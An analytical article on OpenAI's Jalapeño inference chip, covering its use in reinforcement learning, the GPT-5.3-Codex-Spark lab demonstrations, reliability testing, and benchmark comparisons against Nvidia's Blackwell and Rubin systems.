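OpenAI still buys chips from several companies. Until recently it relied almost entirely on Nvidia for training and inference, according to Axios. In June, Axios reported that Nvidia remained a key partner, "especially for training new models". OpenAI had also begun using Cerebras chips for inference. Reuters reported that OpenAI had planned to use AMD's MI300X chips through Microsoft's cloud as early as 2024.

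In August, OpenAI promised to keep deploying accelerators from Nvidia "and other partners" for both training and inference. It didn't say which partners' chips would train models. Friar lists AWS, AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras, CoreWeave, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle among the companies in OpenAI's portfolio. Some sell chips, while others mainly rent out computing capacity or provide data centers.

Altman said on the podcast that OpenAI would continue to need many GPUs because their flexibility suits research. He said a chip optimized for one workload makes more sense as OpenAI becomes surer of what that workload will look like. Research methods may change from week to week, so this is a good reason to do research on GPUs. It applies less to a long training run with settled methods, but immature software would do the most harm there.

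The drawback is continued dependence on Nvidia. TechInsights expects OpenAI to rely on Nvidia for training and says their partnership may account for up to $600 billion of computing by 2030. That is about what 10 gigawatts would cost at the upper end of Jensen Huang's estimate. According to Reuters, OpenAI was cautious about hiring Nvidia's engineers while designing its own chip because it wanted good access to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips.

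OpenAI says a second source improves its bargaining position. Reuters reported that people inside the company already saw the chip as a way to gain leverage over suppliers in February 2025. Friar and TechInsights have since made similar arguments.

That leverage is limited to inference, since OpenAI can't credibly threaten to train its next model on Jalapeño. To gain leverage in training too, it would need chips from AMD or another company that it trusted enough to use for a major training run. While GPUs are scarce, Nvidia can also sell them to someone else, so the threat will matter more once supply catches up with demand.

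### Reinforcement learning mixes both jobs

Training now includes reinforcement learning as well as learning from existing text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program or another model scores its answers, and the model's weights are adjusted to make better answers more likely. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) credits this method with the rapid progress of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

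Writing the answers is ordinary inference. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and two are correct. In a simple version of the method, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the system subtracts the average score from each:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and $n$ is the number of answers. The two correct answers get 0.75 and the six wrong ones get −0.25. The system then changes the weights to make the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight answers are correct, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from them, even though the chips have already spent time generating them.

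Learning from a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so generation accounts for a quarter of the total arithmetic. But generation uses a GPU's arithmetic units poorly. As a hypothetical example, if a GPU reaches 5 percent of its peak speed while generating and 40 percent while learning, generation takes 73 percent of the time. OpenAI hasn't published its actual split of time between the two.

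An inference chip could generate the answers used in reinforcement learning while GPUs compute the gradients. It could also generate synthetic training data and run tests of unfinished models. The savings might be large. If a third of OpenAI's $32 billion for training went to reinforcement learning, and 70 percent of that paid for generating answers, those answers would cost about $7.5 billion, more than half of what OpenAI was projected to spend on serving users in 2026.

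Splitting the work creates two problems. The Jalapeños would need new weights after each update to avoid generating answers with an outdated model. The two kinds of chip would also compute slightly different probabilities, especially if Jalapeño used 4-bit numbers. If the probabilities differed by 0.1 percent per token, always in the same direction, the probability of a 1,000-token answer would be off by a factor of 2.7. The training software can correct for such differences, but large corrections make learning less stable.

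There is little evidence that OpenAI plans to use Jalapeño to generate answers for training. The company's announcements in June and August don't mention it. One chapter of Lorica's interview with Ho is titled "Reinforcement Learning, Agents, and the Growing Need for Inference", so the two at least discussed the connection. Shan and colleagues report that the Jalapeño team is interested in how to use a million sampled answers, but they are writing about extra computation when a finished model answers a question. Still, it would be surprising if OpenAI never tried it, since the work needs the same software as serving users and no customer is waiting if something breaks.

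### Plans for later generations

OpenAI may eventually build a chip for the rest of training too. It told Axios in June 2026 that it was considering using its own chips for training. Ho said the company thought its architecture was very efficient and would "try to maximize our architecture in different dimensions". He gave no date and didn't say whether this meant a separate chip. Deutscher also guessed from the words "multi-generation compute platform" that later chips might train models.

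Broadcom had raised the possibility eight months earlier. On OpenAI's podcast, Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's chip business, compared the platform to Lego and said a future accelerator could target training, inference or research. He also said GPUs might turn out to be better for training. Reuters had reported in early 2025 that OpenAI's engineers wanted each new version of the chip to have broader capabilities.

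The published plans for the next two generations are about inference. In August, OpenAI described the second as "deep in development" and the third as "taking shape". According to ServeTheHome's account of the Hot Chips talk, the second is meant to improve performance per watt and the third to make fast responses economical. Either could include features for training, but OpenAI hasn't announced any.

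A training chip begun in mid-2026 would reach large volumes around mid-2029 if it took as long as Jalapeño, so Nvidia can expect to keep most of OpenAI's training business until then. OpenAI could move faster by adapting the existing design, especially if it has already built more support for training into the second generation than it has disclosed.

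## Testing the chip with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark

When OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, it named only one model as already running on the chip, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark. Spark is a smaller version of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI released it as a research preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers on 12 February 2026, four months before unveiling the chip. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes it as the company's first model for real-time coding, in which a programmer watches the changes appear and can interrupt or redirect the model. Spark makes small, targeted edits and doesn't run tests unless the programmer asks, whereas OpenAI's larger models can work on a task alone for hours.

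OpenAI served Spark on Cerebras chips at more than 1,000 tokens per second. This was OpenAI's first production deployment outside its usual Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras chips*. *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) puts Spark's reported speed at roughly 15 times its predecessor's. Some of that gain presumably comes from Spark's smaller size rather than the chip.

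### How Cerebras reaches 1,000 tokens per second

Chip makers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips. Cerebras keeps most of the wafer as a single chip the size of a dinner plate and spreads fast SRAM memory among its processor cores. This avoids fetching data from external memory, which, as Reuters explained, slows down GPUs. The Cerebras wafer holds 44 gigabytes and reads 21 petabytes per second, so it can read its entire memory in about two microseconds. A Jalapeño has five times as much memory but takes 15 milliseconds to read it all. The wafer's drawback is its small capacity. At one byte per weight, 44 gigabytes hold at most 44 billion weights, so a larger model needs several wafers.

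OpenAI also had to speed up the systems around the model. At 1,000 tokens per second, Spark writes a 200-token edit in 0.2 seconds, and a slow connection could easily add more delay than that. OpenAI kept a connection open between the programmer's computer and its servers, which helped cut the overhead of each round trip by 80 percent and the time to the first token by half.

Spark was a convenient model for testing a fast chip because OpenAI already sold access to it, knew how fast it ran on specialized hardware, and had software that could take advantage of the speed. Its small size probably helped too, since Shan and colleagues note that larger and newer models are harder to get running on a new chip.

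OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want Spark on other hardware. In February it limited the preview to Pro subscribers while Cerebras added data-center capacity, and it warned that users might have to queue when demand was high. It said GPUs still produced the cheapest tokens for broad use. A chip that nearly matched Cerebras's speed at a GPU's cost would let OpenAI offer fast coding to many more people.

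### What OpenAI reported in June

In the June announcement, OpenAI wrote that engineering samples were running machine-learning workloads in the lab "at production target frequency and power", and listed Spark among the workloads. It didn't give Spark's speed on the chip, the number of chips or the number of simultaneous users, and said it was still measuring final performance. Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI and Broadcom hadn't disclosed the frequency or power either. In August, it reported that the lab chips ran at 1.70 gigahertz and were rated at 700 watts.

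The first chips back from a factory often work only partly, and engineers may start them at a low frequency while they look for faults. At 1.70 gigahertz, signals have one clock cycle, or 0.59 nanoseconds, to reach the next stage of the circuit. If the slowest path takes 0.65 nanoseconds, the chip makes errors above about 1.54 gigahertz.

Engineers can often hide such a fault by raising the voltage, which makes the transistors switch faster. The cost is more power:

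$$P \approx C\,V^2 f$$

Here $P$ is the power used for switching, $C$ is the capacitance the chip switches in each cycle, $V$ is the voltage and $f$ is the frequency. Raising the voltage by 10 percent at the same frequency increases this power by 21 percent, for example from 600 watts to 726. A flawed chip can therefore reach its target frequency by using too much power, or stay within its power target by running slowly. If the Jalapeño samples met both targets at once, the design probably has no serious timing fault.

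OpenAI has since changed the targets, and its engineers said at Hot Chips that they planned to raise the frequency to 1.80 gigahertz. The samples were the A0 version of the chip, and Shan and colleagues expect the revised B0 version to deliver about 25 percent more performance per watt. If OpenAI deploys B0, it will have to repeat these measurements.

OpenAI also told Axios in June that the chip's thermal performance was even better than anticipated, but it gave no temperatures. The power readings OpenAI published in August fit this account, since sustained power stayed at or below 550 watts. That leaves room to raise the frequency to 1.80 gigahertz, which at the same voltage would increase power by at most 6 percent, to about 580 watts.

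Lower power could also let OpenAI fit more chips into a data center. If it could plan for 550 watts per chip instead of 700, each chip's share of the system's power would fall from 1.25 kilowatts to 1.10, and 300 megawatts would run about 273,000 chips instead of 240,000. But decode leaves most of the arithmetic units idle, which may explain part of the low reading. OpenAI would need measurements from real traffic, including periods with many long prompts, before it could safely plan for 550 watts.

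### When the first samples arrived

Published accounts disagree about how long OpenAI had been working with the samples by June. Shan and colleagues wrote on 25 August that the results came after only three months of work on actual silicon, which puts the samples' arrival in late May. But ServeTheHome reports that a timeline OpenAI showed at Hot Chips had Codex running in early 2026 and ChatGPT on the chip not long after.

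The chips more likely arrived in late May. Tape-out was in November 2025, and Reuters had reported that finished chips normally take six months from then. OpenAI also spent two months getting three freely downloadable models to high performance, which fits a late spring arrival. OpenAI may have meant the first half of the year by "early 2026", or its slide may have referred to Codex running on an emulator, which engineers commonly use to test software before they have a chip.

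If the samples arrived in late May, OpenAI had Spark running within about a month, which would be very quick for a team with no earlier chip to build on. If they arrived in February or March, the team had three or four months, and the June result would be much less remarkable.

### The August demonstration

Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers demonstrated the Codex command-line tool, which programmers use from a text terminal, with a model nicknamed "Raiku" or "5.3 Codex Spark". It took 1.2 milliseconds per output token:

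$$\frac{1}{0.0012\ \text{seconds per token}} \approx 833\ \text{tokens per second}$$

| | Cerebras service (February) | Jalapeño demonstration (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed with Spark | more than 1,000 tokens per second | about 833 tokens per second |
| Time per token | less than 1 ms | 1.2 ms |
| Memory per chip | 44 GB | 232 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 21 PB/s | 15.4 TB/s |
| Users | ChatGPT Pro subscribers | OpenAI's engineers |

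By these figures, Jalapeño took at least 20 percent longer per token. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because the two tests may have differed in prompt length, the number of chips or simultaneous users, or whether they used speculative decoding.

A programmer might hardly notice this gap. The earlier 50-step coding task takes 130 seconds at 833 tokens per second and 125 seconds at 1,000, including 100 seconds for opening files and running tests. Jalapeño comes this close with ordinary HBM, although one Cerebras wafer has more than 1,300 times the memory bandwidth of one Jalapeño chip. At these speeds, delays other than reading memory evidently take up much of the time spent generating tokens.

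Jalapeño can probably run Spark faster than it did in August. In the 1.2 milliseconds Spark took per token, a tray of eight chips can read up to 148 gigabytes, which should be far more than a small model needs. If OpenAI used a full tray, the chips must have spent most of that time waiting for one another or for the software, and engineers can shorten such waits. They had limited tools for tracing these delays on A0, the chip version tested, but Shan and colleagues say tracing is much better on B0. The open model GPT-OSS 120B took only 0.69 milliseconds per token on A0.

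At Hot Chips, OpenAI also claimed less than a millisecond between tokens on its largest and most capable models, at economical throughput. The Spark demonstration doesn't support that claim, because even a small model took more than a millisecond per token, and nobody has reported how many users the chips were serving at the time.

The engineers also showed other programs running on the chip, including the video game Doom at 36 frames per second and a simulation of flowing liquid in 32-bit arithmetic. These demonstrations, which Codex wrote, are good evidence that programmers can use the chip for unusual tasks, but they have little bearing on the cost of serving ChatGPT.

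### What a fuller test would measure

The Spark tests rule out some of the worst outcomes for a first chip. The processor, memory and serving software work together well enough to run a real OpenAI model quickly, and OpenAI didn't need a second tape-out to get that far. But in the summary of a forum talk on 26 August, OpenAI (2026) went too far by describing Jalapeño as "already proven" to make ChatGPT faster and Codex more responsive. OpenAI hadn't deployed the chip yet, so its evidence came only from the lab.

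Broadcom's Hock Tan said early samples cut inference costs by about half compared with a typical AI GPU, according to HotHardware, which doesn't say which GPU he meant or how Broadcom calculated the saving. A lab can measure how many tokens a chip produces per joule, but the cost of a token also depends on how many years a system lasts and how busy it is, which OpenAI can only estimate from engineering samples.

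Reliability takes far more testing than a demonstration can provide. If chips fail at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ chip-hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5 percent gives a cautious upper limit for the failure rate after a test without failures:

$$\lambda \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 100 chips ran for 30 days (72,000 chip-hours) without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as one per 24,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a site with 240,000 chips would lose ten chips an hour. To lower that limit to one an hour, OpenAI would have to run 1,000 chips for 30 days without a failure. Even that test wouldn't reveal faults that appear only after years of use.

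Shan and colleagues report that the trays have redundancy and that OpenAI can use a chip even if some of its cores or memory channels are defective. This lets OpenAI use more of the chips the factory makes, but those with disabled parts may be slower than the samples in the lab. A proper test should therefore use chips from ordinary production runs, including some with disabled parts.

A test with many users should record the slowest responses as well as the average. If one request in a hundred gets stuck in a queue, about 40 percent of 50-step coding tasks will have at least one such delay ($1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.395$). The 1.2-millisecond figure comes without data on the slowest responses. Spark would be a good model for this test because OpenAI could replay the same coding sessions on Jalapeño and Cerebras and gradually add users until the responses became too slow.

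The same sessions could show whether Spark's answers are as good on Jalapeño as on other chips. In February, OpenAI evaluated Spark on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0, two sets of programming tasks. It hasn't published scores for Spark on Jalapeño, so outsiders can't tell whether the model loses accuracy on the chip, for example from lower-precision arithmetic.

Spark is also too small to test the part of the design meant for very large models. By August, the team had split a model's matrices across 32 chips, up from eight just over a week before, but OpenAI hasn't published a test that uses the full network of 2,048 chips. OpenAI says Jalapeño's advantage over other hardware grew in internal tests on the company's own frontier models. Those results would be more relevant to most of ChatGPT's traffic than a fast demonstration of Spark, but OpenAI gave no figures.

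In August, OpenAI listed four jobs that remained before deployment: completing production qualification, developing the software further, preparing to operate the chips at scale and validating performance on more models. Production qualification checks that manufactured chips meet their specifications and can withstand long use. Shan and colleagues call the software "already proven" and expect most of the remaining difficulties to involve production and running the data centers. OpenAI's caution about the software seems more justified, because throughput was still changing substantially from week to week.

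OpenAI plans to put the first systems into service before it finishes collecting reliability data in January 2027. That is a reasonable risk if there are only a few systems and OpenAI can move their users back to GPUs or Cerebras when something breaks.

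## Comparing the chip with Nvidia's

OpenAI demonstrated Spark on Jalapeño without an Nvidia chip for comparison, but the results it published on 25 August 2026 compare the two companies' chips on three freely downloadable models. On each model, Jalapeño did more work per watt of rated power than Nvidia's Blackwell generation and finished answers sooner.

### How OpenAI ran the tests

OpenAI used InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, the firm that Shan and colleagues write for. The benchmark sends requests to a working system and times the whole process of serving them. Each request in these tests had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000, with no follow-up question.

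Testers repeat the run with different numbers of simultaneous requests and record the speed for each user and the total output. The Pareto frontier is the curve formed by the settings that no other setting beats on both measures. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI compared Jalapeño's curve with the best results for other chips as of July 2026.

OpenAI then divided throughput by each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for Nvidia's GB200 and 1,400 for the newer GB300. The throughput figures below count both prompt and generated tokens.

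OpenAI supplied all of these figures, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed*. Shan and colleagues watched InferenceX runs in the lab, which makes a gross error unlikely, but they didn't run the full set of tests. Peddie (2026) therefore goes too far in *OpenAI’s Jalapeño* in writing that the efficiency numbers "hold up under independent testing". Independent testing would require outsiders to choose the settings and run the chips themselves.

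### Results for the three models

OpenAI used its own GPT-OSS 120B, the smallest of the three, to test the limits of speed.

| GPT-OSS 120B | Jalapeño | GB200 | Jalapeño's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput (tokens per second per kilowatt) | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.9× |
| End-to-end latency | 1.03 s | 1.80 s | 1.7× |
| Fastest token rate for one user (per second) | 1,459 | 535 | 2.7× |
| Throughput per kilowatt at the GB200's fastest rate | 22,935 | 427 | 53.7× |

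DeepSeek R1 has about 670 billion weights.

| DeepSeek R1 | Jalapeño | GB300 | Jalapeño's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput (tokens per second per kilowatt) | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.7× |
| End-to-end latency | 1.65 s | 5.99 s | 3.6× |
| Fastest token rate for one user (per second) | 700 | 169 | 4.1× |
| Throughput per kilowatt at the GB300's fastest rate | 12,258 | 118 | 104.3× |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion weights and tests how well the work spreads over many chips.

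| Kimi K2.5 | Jalapeño | GB300 | Jalapeño's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput (tokens per second per kilowatt) | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.5× |
| End-to-end latency | 1.56 s | 5.31 s | 3.4× |
| Fastest token rate for one user (per second) | 694 | 182 | 3.8× |
| Throughput per kilowatt at the GB300's fastest rate | 6,744 | 120 | 56.1× |

The latencies appear to come from the fast end of each curve. At 169 tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer takes 5.9 seconds, which is almost exactly the GB300's latency with DeepSeek R1. Users of a Jalapeño system running at peak throughput would wait longer than 1.65 seconds.

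With GPT-OSS, Jalapeño generated tokens 2.7 times as fast as the GB200 but completed the answer only 1.7 times as fast, in 1.03 seconds rather than 1.80. Generating tokens (decode) took about 0.7 seconds on Jalapeño, and processing the prompt (prefill) presumably took most of the rest. On the GB200, decode took nearly all of the 1.80 seconds. If the latency and the token rate come from the same runs, Jalapeño's advantage here was entirely in decode, and its prefill may even have been slower.

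Jalapeño's advantage at peak throughput shrinks from 1.9 to 1.7 to 1.5 as the models get larger. OpenAI suggests the opposite, based on unpublished tests in which Jalapeño's lead widened on OpenAI's own frontier models. The GPT-OSS test used an older Nvidia system, so only the DeepSeek and Kimi results are directly comparable, and two models are too few to establish a trend. Still, the public results don't support the idea that Jalapeño's efficiency advantage over its rivals increases with model size.

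### Chip power and system power

Jalapeño's lead over Nvidia's GB300 depends on measuring throughput per watt. At its peak with DeepSeek R1, one Jalapeño processed about 13,700 tokens per second, compared with about 16,500 for one GB300 GPU. The Nvidia chip was 20 percent faster but is rated for twice the power.

The rated power of the chips leaves out host processors, switches and other equipment. A Jalapeño system draws 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so it processes 11,000 tokens per second per kilowatt. If a GB300 system drew 2 kilowatts per GPU, it would process about 8,200, and Jalapeño's advantage would be 1.3 times instead of 1.7. The advantage would stay at 1.7 only if the GB300 system drew 2.5 kilowatts per GPU.

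However, Jalapeño's sustained power never exceeded 550 of its rated 700 watts in these tests, so using rated power may understate its efficiency. OpenAI did not report measured power for the Nvidia chips. Shan and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using the total power a data center needs from the utility, and still found Jalapeño ahead of Blackwell in almost all scenarios.

### Why some ratios reach 54 to 104

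The largest ratios compare the chips at the fastest token rate Nvidia's system could reach. Only a single user, or very few, can get that rate. With DeepSeek R1, the GB300 system processed a request of about 9,000 tokens in 5.99 seconds and achieved 118 tokens per second per kilowatt. For one request at a time, that implies a rated power of

$$\frac{9{,}000}{5.99 \times 118} \approx 12.7\ \text{kilowatts}$$

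That is about nine GPUs serving one user. Shan and colleagues confirm that the corresponding GB200 result with GPT-OSS comes from a run that handled one request at a time.

At the same 169 tokens per second for each user, Jalapeño processed 12,258 tokens per second per kilowatt, or about 8,600 per chip. Each user accounts for about 1,500 tokens per second, so each chip was serving between five and six users. The factor of 104 therefore compares Jalapeño still running a sizable batch with an Nvidia system that can't go any faster.

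A small change in the required speed greatly changes such a ratio. With Kimi K2.5, it is 1.5 at peak throughput, more than 9 at 100 tokens per second per user (according to Shan and colleagues), and 56 at 182. There is no GB300 result above 182.

For work that can run in large batches, the ratios of 1.5 to 1.9 are the better guide because they compare each system at its most efficient setting. An operator short of power would rarely give nine GPUs to one customer. But the peak figures don't reflect how fast each user received tokens at that setting. For a programmer who needs perhaps 100 tokens per second, the advantage is somewhere between the two extremes.

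### Which tests used speculative decoding

The GB300's limit of 169 tokens per second also depends on the software setup. OpenAI labels all the results in the three tables as single-token prediction, so neither chip used speculative decoding.

ServeTheHome's live report from Hot Chips says that the Nvidia baselines used multi-token prediction. But it also describes a separate DeepSeek R1 test in which only the GB300 used the technique, and says Jalapeño's lead was narrower there than in the plain test. The narrower lead would make little sense if the Nvidia baselines in the plain test had already used multi-token prediction, so OpenAI's labels are probably right.

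| Comparison | Jalapeño | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's main tests with three models | without | without |
| OpenAI's second DeepSeek R1 test, against the GB300 | without | with |
| Shan and colleagues' overall comparison per megawatt | without | with |
| Shan and colleagues' comparison with Rubin | without | with |

In the second DeepSeek R1 test, Jalapeño had about 1.5 times the GB300's peak throughput per kilowatt and 2.2 times lower latency. If Jalapeño's latency was again 1.65 seconds, the GB300's fell from 5.99 seconds in the first test to about 3.6. The GB300's peak throughput rose by only about a tenth, as expected for large batches.

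Speculative decoding also undermines the factor of 104. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) shows the GB300 still serving DeepSeek R1 at 300 tokens per second per user, presumably with speculative decoding. At 169 tokens per second per user, it would then have room for many users. Anyone who wanted fast answers from a GB300 would turn on speculative decoding, so few operators would see a hundredfold difference.

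Jalapeño should also benefit once OpenAI adds speculative decoding. At Hot Chips, OpenAI predicted that latency would improve a further three- to fivefold at the same efficiency, but it has not published a result for Jalapeño with the technique. In OpenAI's test, speculative decoding improved the GB300's fastest answer by a factor of only about 1.6, although that isn't quite the same measure.

### The comparison with Vera Rubin

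Constantin notes that OpenAI didn't test Jalapeño against Vera Rubin, which had just started shipping. Shan and colleagues consider Rubin the fairer comparison and say they would expect a chip like Jalapeño to beat Blackwell. Jalapeño and Rubin both use HBM4, while Blackwell uses an older generation of memory. Rubin has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of Blackwell Ultra, which gives it much of Jalapeño's advantage in decode.

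In July, the cloud company CoreWeave reported the first measured Rubin results. Running DeepSeek R1, Rubin produced ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt as the GB200. Ibarra and colleagues found that this comparison used GB200 results from 2025. Compared with the GB300's July 2026 results, Rubin's advantage was close to 2 times at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user and about 4 times at 200. It reached 5.4 times at 300, the last point on the GB300's curve and a "barely viable" one. Nvidia's large ratios therefore have partly the same cause as OpenAI's.

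Shan and colleagues compared CoreWeave's Rubin results with Jalapeño's. Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt, even though only Rubin used speculative decoding. The cost per token was about the same. They consider the comparison valid because these were the best public Rubin figures, the software for both chips was immature, and Rubin reached tape-out a month before Jalapeño. But CoreWeave's figures came from a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis hadn't verified them.

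The other published ratios suggest that Jalapeño's lead over Rubin is less secure for low-cost work in large batches than for fast answers. Jalapeño's peak throughput per kilowatt was about 1.5 times that of a GB300 with speculative decoding, while Rubin achieved nearly twice the GB300's throughput at low speeds. These ratios use different measures of power and count different tokens, so they can't show which chip is ahead.

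Rubin also has time to improve. At 200 tokens per second for each user, its tokens cost about a fifth as much as the GB200's did in 2025, but a third as much as the GB200's did in July 2026. Better software had therefore raised the GB200's output to about 1.7 times its 2025 level on the same hardware. A similar gain for Rubin could come well before Jalapeño reaches large volumes in late 2027. Peddie thinks the real question about the chip is whether OpenAI can build and install enough Jalapeños before Rubin's software catches up. Shan and colleagues attribute Jalapeño's lead to how quickly OpenAI got its software working, and don't think Nvidia's hardware is inferior.

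### The improved version, B0

OpenAI ran all these tests on A0. The factory was already making B0 in August, and Shan and colleagues expect it to improve performance per watt by 25 percent. That would let a data center do the same work with 20 percent less power.

If the whole gain applied to DeepSeek R1, peak throughput would rise from 19,641 to about 24,600 tokens per second per kilowatt. Jalapeño's lead over the GB300 would grow from 1.7 times to 2.1 times, or from 1.5 times to 1.9 times if only the Nvidia system used speculative decoding. The gain may be smaller in practice, because some of it may come from faster arithmetic, which does little for small batches limited by memory. OpenAI hasn't said how much.

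B0 is separate from the second-generation chip. Constantin reported in August that the second generation would reach tape-out in the coming months.

### Long agent sessions

Answering a single 8,000-token prompt is very different from a coding agent's work. On 24 August, the day before OpenAI published its results, SemiAnalysis released a more realistic test. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes the test, which replays 393 recorded Claude Code sessions by the firm's own staff, with many simulated users at once. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, and one request in ten had more than 272,000 input tokens.

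Most of that input repeats earlier steps, so the system can reuse the KV cache from those steps if it is still stored. In the imaginary model that stores 330 kilobytes per token, the cache for an 88,000-token session takes up 29 gigabytes, compared with 3 gigabytes for an InferenceX request. The software has to decide which sessions' caches to keep, send each request to the chips that hold its cache, and move some of the cache to the host computers' ordinary memory. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact*, none of this overhead shows up in a single-turn test.

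AMD's experience shows how much software can matter. Its MI355X chip could run short, single-turn requests with the large open model Kimi K3 on the day the model was released. But Quilici and colleagues found the standard open-source software "completely unusable" on the chip for long sessions in the first week.

They still consider fixed-length tests useful for measuring the basic performance of a chip and its kernels without the complications of managing sessions. Jalapeño also has one clear advantage for long sessions, which is that it has about 330 gigabytes of HBM per kilowatt of rated power, roughly twice as much as Rubin at its lower rating of 1,800 watts.

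Each tray of eight Jalapeños has a host with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory, less than the tray's 1.86 terabytes of HBM. Quilici and colleagues write that moving caches to ordinary memory works best when a system has 1.5 to 3 times as much ordinary memory as HBM for the cache. If a Jalapeño system ran out of HBM, it might have to discard caches and process long histories again, which requires prefill, probably not its strongest point.

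### Newer and larger models

By August, all three models in OpenAI's tests were behind the best open ones, and Nvidia and AMD had published AgentX results for DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion weights) and Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion). Shan and colleagues call this a limitation because newer and larger models are harder to get running on a new chip, though they add that the models OpenAI chose "aren't exactly small".

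One tray of eight Jalapeños has enough memory to run Kimi K3. At about 4.25 bits per weight, the model takes up roughly 1,490 gigabytes, which leaves about 370 gigabytes free. The model doesn't fit on a single Nvidia B200 server. OpenAI would need to write new kernels to run it on Jalapeño. Codex wrote the kernels for the three older models within two months.

CoreWeave's Rubin results also come from DeepSeek R1, so they have the same weakness. Ibarra and colleagues think testing on an older model puts Rubin at a disadvantage, because Rubin's larger and faster memory should help most with models of several trillion weights. Jalapeño's HBM4 might give it a similar benefit, but nobody has published a test of either chip on such a model that would allow a comparison.

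### Results since August

Nvidia has published more demanding tests of Rubin since CoreWeave's. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), also from 24 August, it claimed that Rubin delivered up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on agent work. According to Nvidia's technical account, the test ran DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second for each user, and SemiAnalysis had yet to review the result. The gap may be so large partly because the GB300 was near its limit at that speed, as it was in OpenAI's tests.

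Nvidia's Rubin first appeared in MLPerf, an industry benchmark suite, in November. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a more than tenfold gain in throughput per watt over the previous generation for agents. In this workload, the conversation history grows from turn to turn (NVIDIA, 2026). Jalapeño has no public AgentX or MLPerf results to compare with these.

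*The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Google's TPUv7 chip, Ironwood, delivered up to 50 percent more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 in a single-turn test in September. But many of Google's customers also wanted to see AgentX results.

Jalapeño also has a new competitor in generation speed. NVIDIA says its Groq 3 LPX system is in full production and generated 3,400 tokens per second running Gemma 4 31B, an open model, in sessions of 100,000 tokens. That is more than twice Jalapeño's best rate with GPT-OSS, although the models and prompt lengths differ. Because the LPX has so little memory per tray, Jalapeño is more likely to have an advantage in serving large models to many users than in speed.
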